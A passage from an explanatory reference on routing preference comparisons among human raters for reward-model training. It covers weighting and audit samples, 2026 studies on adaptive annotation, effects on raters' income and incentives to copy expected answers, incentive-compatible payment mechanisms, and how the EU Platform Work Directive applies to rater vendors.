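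| Neglected rater's probability | Weight of each of their labels | Variance multiplied by | Equivalent number of random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (an equal share) | 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1.4 | 7,300 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 5.0 | 2,000 |
| 0.001% | 2,000 | 41 | 240 |

One neglected rater out of 50 can therefore make the estimate unreliable. In the last row, nine out of ten datasets would contain no label from that rater, so the average would leave that person out and still look precise.

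If 5% of comparisons are assigned at random, each rater has at least a 0.1% chance of getting any given comparison. In the worst case, the router sends all the other comparisons to one rater. The variance is then 19.6 times as large as with random assignment, so the 10,000 labels are only as informative as 510 randomly assigned ones. About 500 of them were assigned at random anyway, so weighting the other 9,500 adds almost nothing.

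A simpler method is to mark the random assignments when they are made and analyse them separately as an audit sample, which needs no weights. With 500 labels, the standard error of a rate for the whole pool is about 2.2 percentage points, but each rater has only ten labels. Reducing the standard error for each rater to 5 points would take about 100 labels per rater, or 5,000 in total.

The developer can get more out of the audit sample by combining it with a reward model's predictions:

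estimate = average prediction for all comparisons + average of (label − prediction) in the audit sample.

Suppose the model predicts that raters prefer the longer response 60% of the time. In the audit sample, they prefer it 4 percentage points less often than predicted, so the corrected estimate is 56%. The correction works even if favoured raters supplied all the training data, as long as that data excluded the audit labels. Better predictions make the differences between predicted and actual labels smaller, which reduces the standard error. If these differences have a variance of 0.16, the standard error falls from 2.2 points to 1.8.

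### Adaptive annotation with valid estimates

Two studies from 2026 combine this kind of correction with adaptive sampling. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) introduces perspective-driven inference, which estimates the average rating in each demographic group. The method uses a language model to rate every text and a limited number of human ratings to correct the model's ratings.

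Half of the human ratings, 100 out of 200, come from random sampling. A second model uses these ratings to predict the language model's squared error from a rater's gender, age and other characteristics. Over three further batches, the method samples more ratings from groups with large predicted errors, but mixes in some uniform sampling so that no sampling probability reaches zero. Inverse-probability weights correct for the uneven sampling.

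A router that scores raters by their agreement with a model would give less work to those who disagree with it, treating them as unreliable. Perspective-driven inference gives them more work, because it takes disagreement as a sign that the model has more to learn from them.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on stored ratings of politeness, offensiveness and sarcasm, about 1,000 for each task. The table compares the method with uniform sampling plus the same kind of correction. Errors are in percentage points, averaged over 20 trials.

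| Task and group | Ratings, uniform | Ratings, adaptive | Error, uniform | Error, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, aged 50 and over | 9.2 | 12.2 | 13.63 | 11.23 |
| Politeness, mean of three age groups | | | 6.35 | 7.10 |
| Offensiveness, aged 50 and over | 21.6 | 25.8 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
| Offensiveness, mean of three age groups | | | 3.86 | 6.04 |
| Sarcasm, Black raters | 22.9 | 31.7 | 8.67 | 8.21 |
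| Sarcasm, mean of four ethnic groups | | | 8.59 | 9.51 |

The targeted group gained a little each time, but the average got worse. For offensiveness, the error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.38 to 7.31 points, although they lost only about two ratings out of 87. The uneven weights probably contributed more to that increase than the missing ratings did.

The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value for the targeted groups in at least 95% of trials, while the language model's own intervals often missed it. The method has no advantage when the language model is equally wrong about every group, as it was on two other datasets about irony and hate speech. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend checking for this in the random phase before choosing adaptive sampling. They also warn that the method oversamples both groups the model is wrong about and groups whose members disagree among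 themselves, because it can't tell them apart.

*Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains on votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena. The site shows some kinds of model pair more often than others. The researchers estimated how often users would find at least one response acceptable if the site showed three kinds of pair equally often: two closed models, two open-weight models, and one of each. They hid the users' votes, let the algorithm choose some to reveal, and predicted the rest from features that included a reward model's scores.

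A vote whose remaining uncertainty has variance σ² adds σ²/π to the variance of the estimate if the algorithm reveals it with probability π. The best π is proportional to the standard deviation, σ. Suppose half the votes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the other half have 0.4, and the budget covers a quarter of all votes. Revealing 10% of the first half and 40% of the second gives a variance 26% lower than revealing 25% of each. Chae and colleagues also multiply σ by how much the vote matters to the question, so a vote on a rarely shown type of pair is more likely to be revealed.

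The algorithm can't calculate σ before it has labels, so it starts with a random pilot batch. The theory also requires every probability to stay above a fixed minimum. Across 1,000 repetitions with 21,685 sessions each, adaptive selection reduced the typical error by 55% to 62% compared with random selection. When the budget covered 30% to 50% of the votes, it needed 37% to 48% fewer labels for equally narrow confidence intervals. With all votes revealed, the estimated rates were 0.967 for the site's actual mix of pairs and 0.958 for equal exposure. At a 30% budget, the typical error was 0.0086 with random selection, nearly as large as the 0.009 difference between those rates, and 0.0033 with adaptive selection.

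In the same study, another test on case notes about homeless people found that choosing labels by uncertainty alone produced little of the gain. So a router built to train a good reward model may not collect the best data for answering a question about the pool.

Both studies chose which existing labels to reveal and sent no new comparisons to people. In the LMArena data, each vote came from whichever user happened to cast it. The studies support the weighting and the random pilot, but they didn't test routing.

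*Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to choosing between raters. Its method divides a budget among annotation sources, such as experts and language models, using estimates of each source's cost, bias and noise. The annotations are used only to predict outcomes, and observed outcomes then correct the predictions, so a biased source makes the final estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. In simulations, the squared error was 20.58% lower than without annotations for medical decisions and 10.77% lower for educational ones.

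A biased source is often worth using only in small amounts. Suppose an action was taken half the time, there are ten recorded yes-or-no outcomes with a variance of 0.25, and a source is biased by 20 percentage points but no noisier than real outcomes. Xiang and colleagues' formula for a single action then gives the lowest variance with two annotations, and a third increases it. For preference data, the audit sample could serve as the observed outcomes.

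### Income and access to work

Raters who are paid per comparison can lose income because the router's estimates of them are uncertain. In the example at the start of this reference, a new rater's chance of getting the next comparison became 22% if they got their first gold item right and 2% if they got it wrong. If there are 1,000 comparisons a week at $1 each, and the router updates its estimates only at the end of the week, the rater's expected earnings for the week are $220 after a right answer and $20 after a wrong one. A rater who is right 90% of the time would have a 10% chance of ending up with the lower figure.

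A rater's income also varies when the estimates stay the same. If the router makes 20 draws a week and a rater has a 10% chance of winning each one, the rater gets no work in 12% of weeks. The 0.1% minimum that keeps the data usable does not protect the rater, since it amounts to only ten comparisons out of 10,000.

Kang and Tay mention that a platform may also pay workers according to their estimated reliability. The score then affects both how much work a rater gets and the fee for it. If a lower score halves a rater's work and cuts the fee by 10%, the rater earns 55% less. In their model, the platform can measure reliability only with gold tasks, which become rarer over time. Under one of their strategies, if the first 10,000 tasks include about 100 gold ones, the next 30,000 include only about 100 more, so a rater who has improved would wait a long time for the chance to show it.

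Some raters may instead get too much work. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that their method requires more work from groups that are often already marginalised, and say that pay should reflect this. A router could similarly send most of the distressing material to the few people who judge it best. Limiting how much of each type of content a rater receives would prevent this, but the labels would provide somewhat less information.

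### Copying the expected answer

Raters who know or suspect that agreement brings work have a reason to report what they expect others to say instead of what they think. In the example with long and short responses, honest raters who prefer short ones scored 74%. If they can guess which response the model scores higher and choose it 90% of the time, their score rises to 90%. If all of them do this, the longer response wins 90% of the disputed votes and its lead in the reward model reaches 2.2, even though half the pool prefers the shorter one.

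This behaviour would improve raters' results on most quality checks. Raters would agree with each other more often and be more consistent on repeated items, because the expected answer stays the same. The audit sample wouldn't reveal the copying, since raters who copy would also copy there. A rater who asks a chatbot which response is better might even agree with the reward model more often than someone who reads both responses carefully.

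The organiser can reduce the incentive by counting only gold items with factual answers towards a rater's score, and by telling raters that their answers on matters of taste don't affect it. Raters may still recognise gold items and save their effort for them, but this is a smaller problem.

### What incentive-compatible mechanisms assume

Economists call a mechanism incentive-compatible if nobody can gain by misreporting private information. Crowdsourcing researchers have mostly applied the idea to fees. In the earlier example, the specialist's label is worth 0.5, the generalist's label is worth 0.25 and costs $1, and a dollar buys 0.1 elsewhere. The generalist's label is worth 0.15 after the fee, so the platform should choose the specialist at any fee below $3.50. A specialist who would work for $3 can therefore ask for $3.49. If the platform instead pays the specialist $3.50 whatever fee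 under $3.50 they ask for, they gain nothing by exaggerating.

This rule requires the platform to know what each rater's labels are worth. If the platform has to learn that, a rater's requested fee affects who gets tried, and therefore what the platform learns and what it later pays. *An Incentive Compatible Multi-Armed-Bandit Crowdsourcing Mechanism with Quality Assurance* (Jain, Gujar and colleagues, 2015) handles this with a mechanism that first tries workers without regard to the fees they request. It then chooses the cheapest group whose combined answer should reach a target accuracy. Asking for less never reduces a worker's share of the work, which makes it possible to design payments under which workers do best by being honest.

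Earlier results on advertising auctions, which Jain and colleagues cite, show that separating learning from choosing increases regret. Regret in deterministic mechanisms of this kind grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, compared with the square root of T for a randomised mechanism. Ignoring constants, that is a regret of 464 against 100 after 10,000 rounds. Thompson sampling mixes learning and choosing in every round, so adding these payments to the router would need a new proof.

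The model's assumptions fit preference data poorly. It assumes that all tasks are identical yes-or-no questions with a true label, that each worker has a fixed accuracy of at least 50%, and that workers can misreport only the cost of their work. Real comparisons differ in difficulty and often have no agreed answer, and some raters may do worse than chance on a topic. The model also leaves out effort, so it offers no defence against raters who skim or copy.

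### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers online work as well as the delivery and driving work it is best known for. Its preamble mentions platforms for small online tasks "such as tagging". A company counts as a digital labour platform if it provides a service at a client's request and at least partly by electronic means, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The directive's definition of automated decision-making explicitly includes decisions about access to work assignments.

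The directive therefore seems to cover a vendor that supplies raters to AI developers and routes comparisons between them. It applies only to work done in the EU, but the vendor can be based anywhere, so a vendor in California has duties towards a rater in Lisbon. It is less clear whether the directive covers a developer that routes comparisons among its own office staff, because organising their work may not be an essential part of any service to a client.

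| Rule | Consequence for a router |
|---|---|
| Platforms must explain the main parameters and their relative importance, by the first working day (Article 9) | The vendor has to tell raters how gold items and agreement affect their work |
| Platforms may not process personal data to infer ethnicity, political opinions, religion or emotional state (Article 7) | The router may not guess a rater's group from their votes to fill a quota, or estimate how distressed they are |
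| A human must decide to restrict or suspend an account (Article 10) | The router may not cut someone off by itself |
| Workers can get an explanation, and a reply to a request for review within two weeks (Article 11) | The vendor should keep the scores and probabilities behind each assignment |
| Workers can take their data elsewhere, including ratings (Article 9) | A new vendor could use a rater's old record as a prior |

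The rule about human decisions may be the hardest to apply. The preamble defines restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. Thompson sampling never formally excludes a rater, but it can reduce a rater's share of assignments to almost nothing, and the directive sets no threshold at which this becomes a restriction. A cautious vendor would have a person review the case whenever a rater's share falls below some minimum.

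The ban on inferring sensitive traits also makes it harder to use quotas for fairness, because they require knowing which group each rater belongs to. Asking raters doesn't fully solve the problem, since the preamble says that platforms should not rely on workers' consent to process their data.

These data rules apply to self-employed raters as well as employees, although raters who count as business users under a separate EU regulation use that regulation's review procedure instead. The health and safety rules, which forbid automated systems that put workers under undue pressure, cover only employees. Many nominally self-employed raters might count as employees, since the directive presumes employment where the facts indicate direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise.

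Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. Only four did so in time, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, named three countries that had done so, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, and said that about half of the other 24 were debating legislation. The keywords of an article by Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, add Lithuania.

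A directive applies to governments, so vendors in the remaining countries generally don't have these duties until national laws create them. Raters there can still use the EU's general data protection law, which lets people contest significant decisions that are fully automated and ask for a human to intervene.
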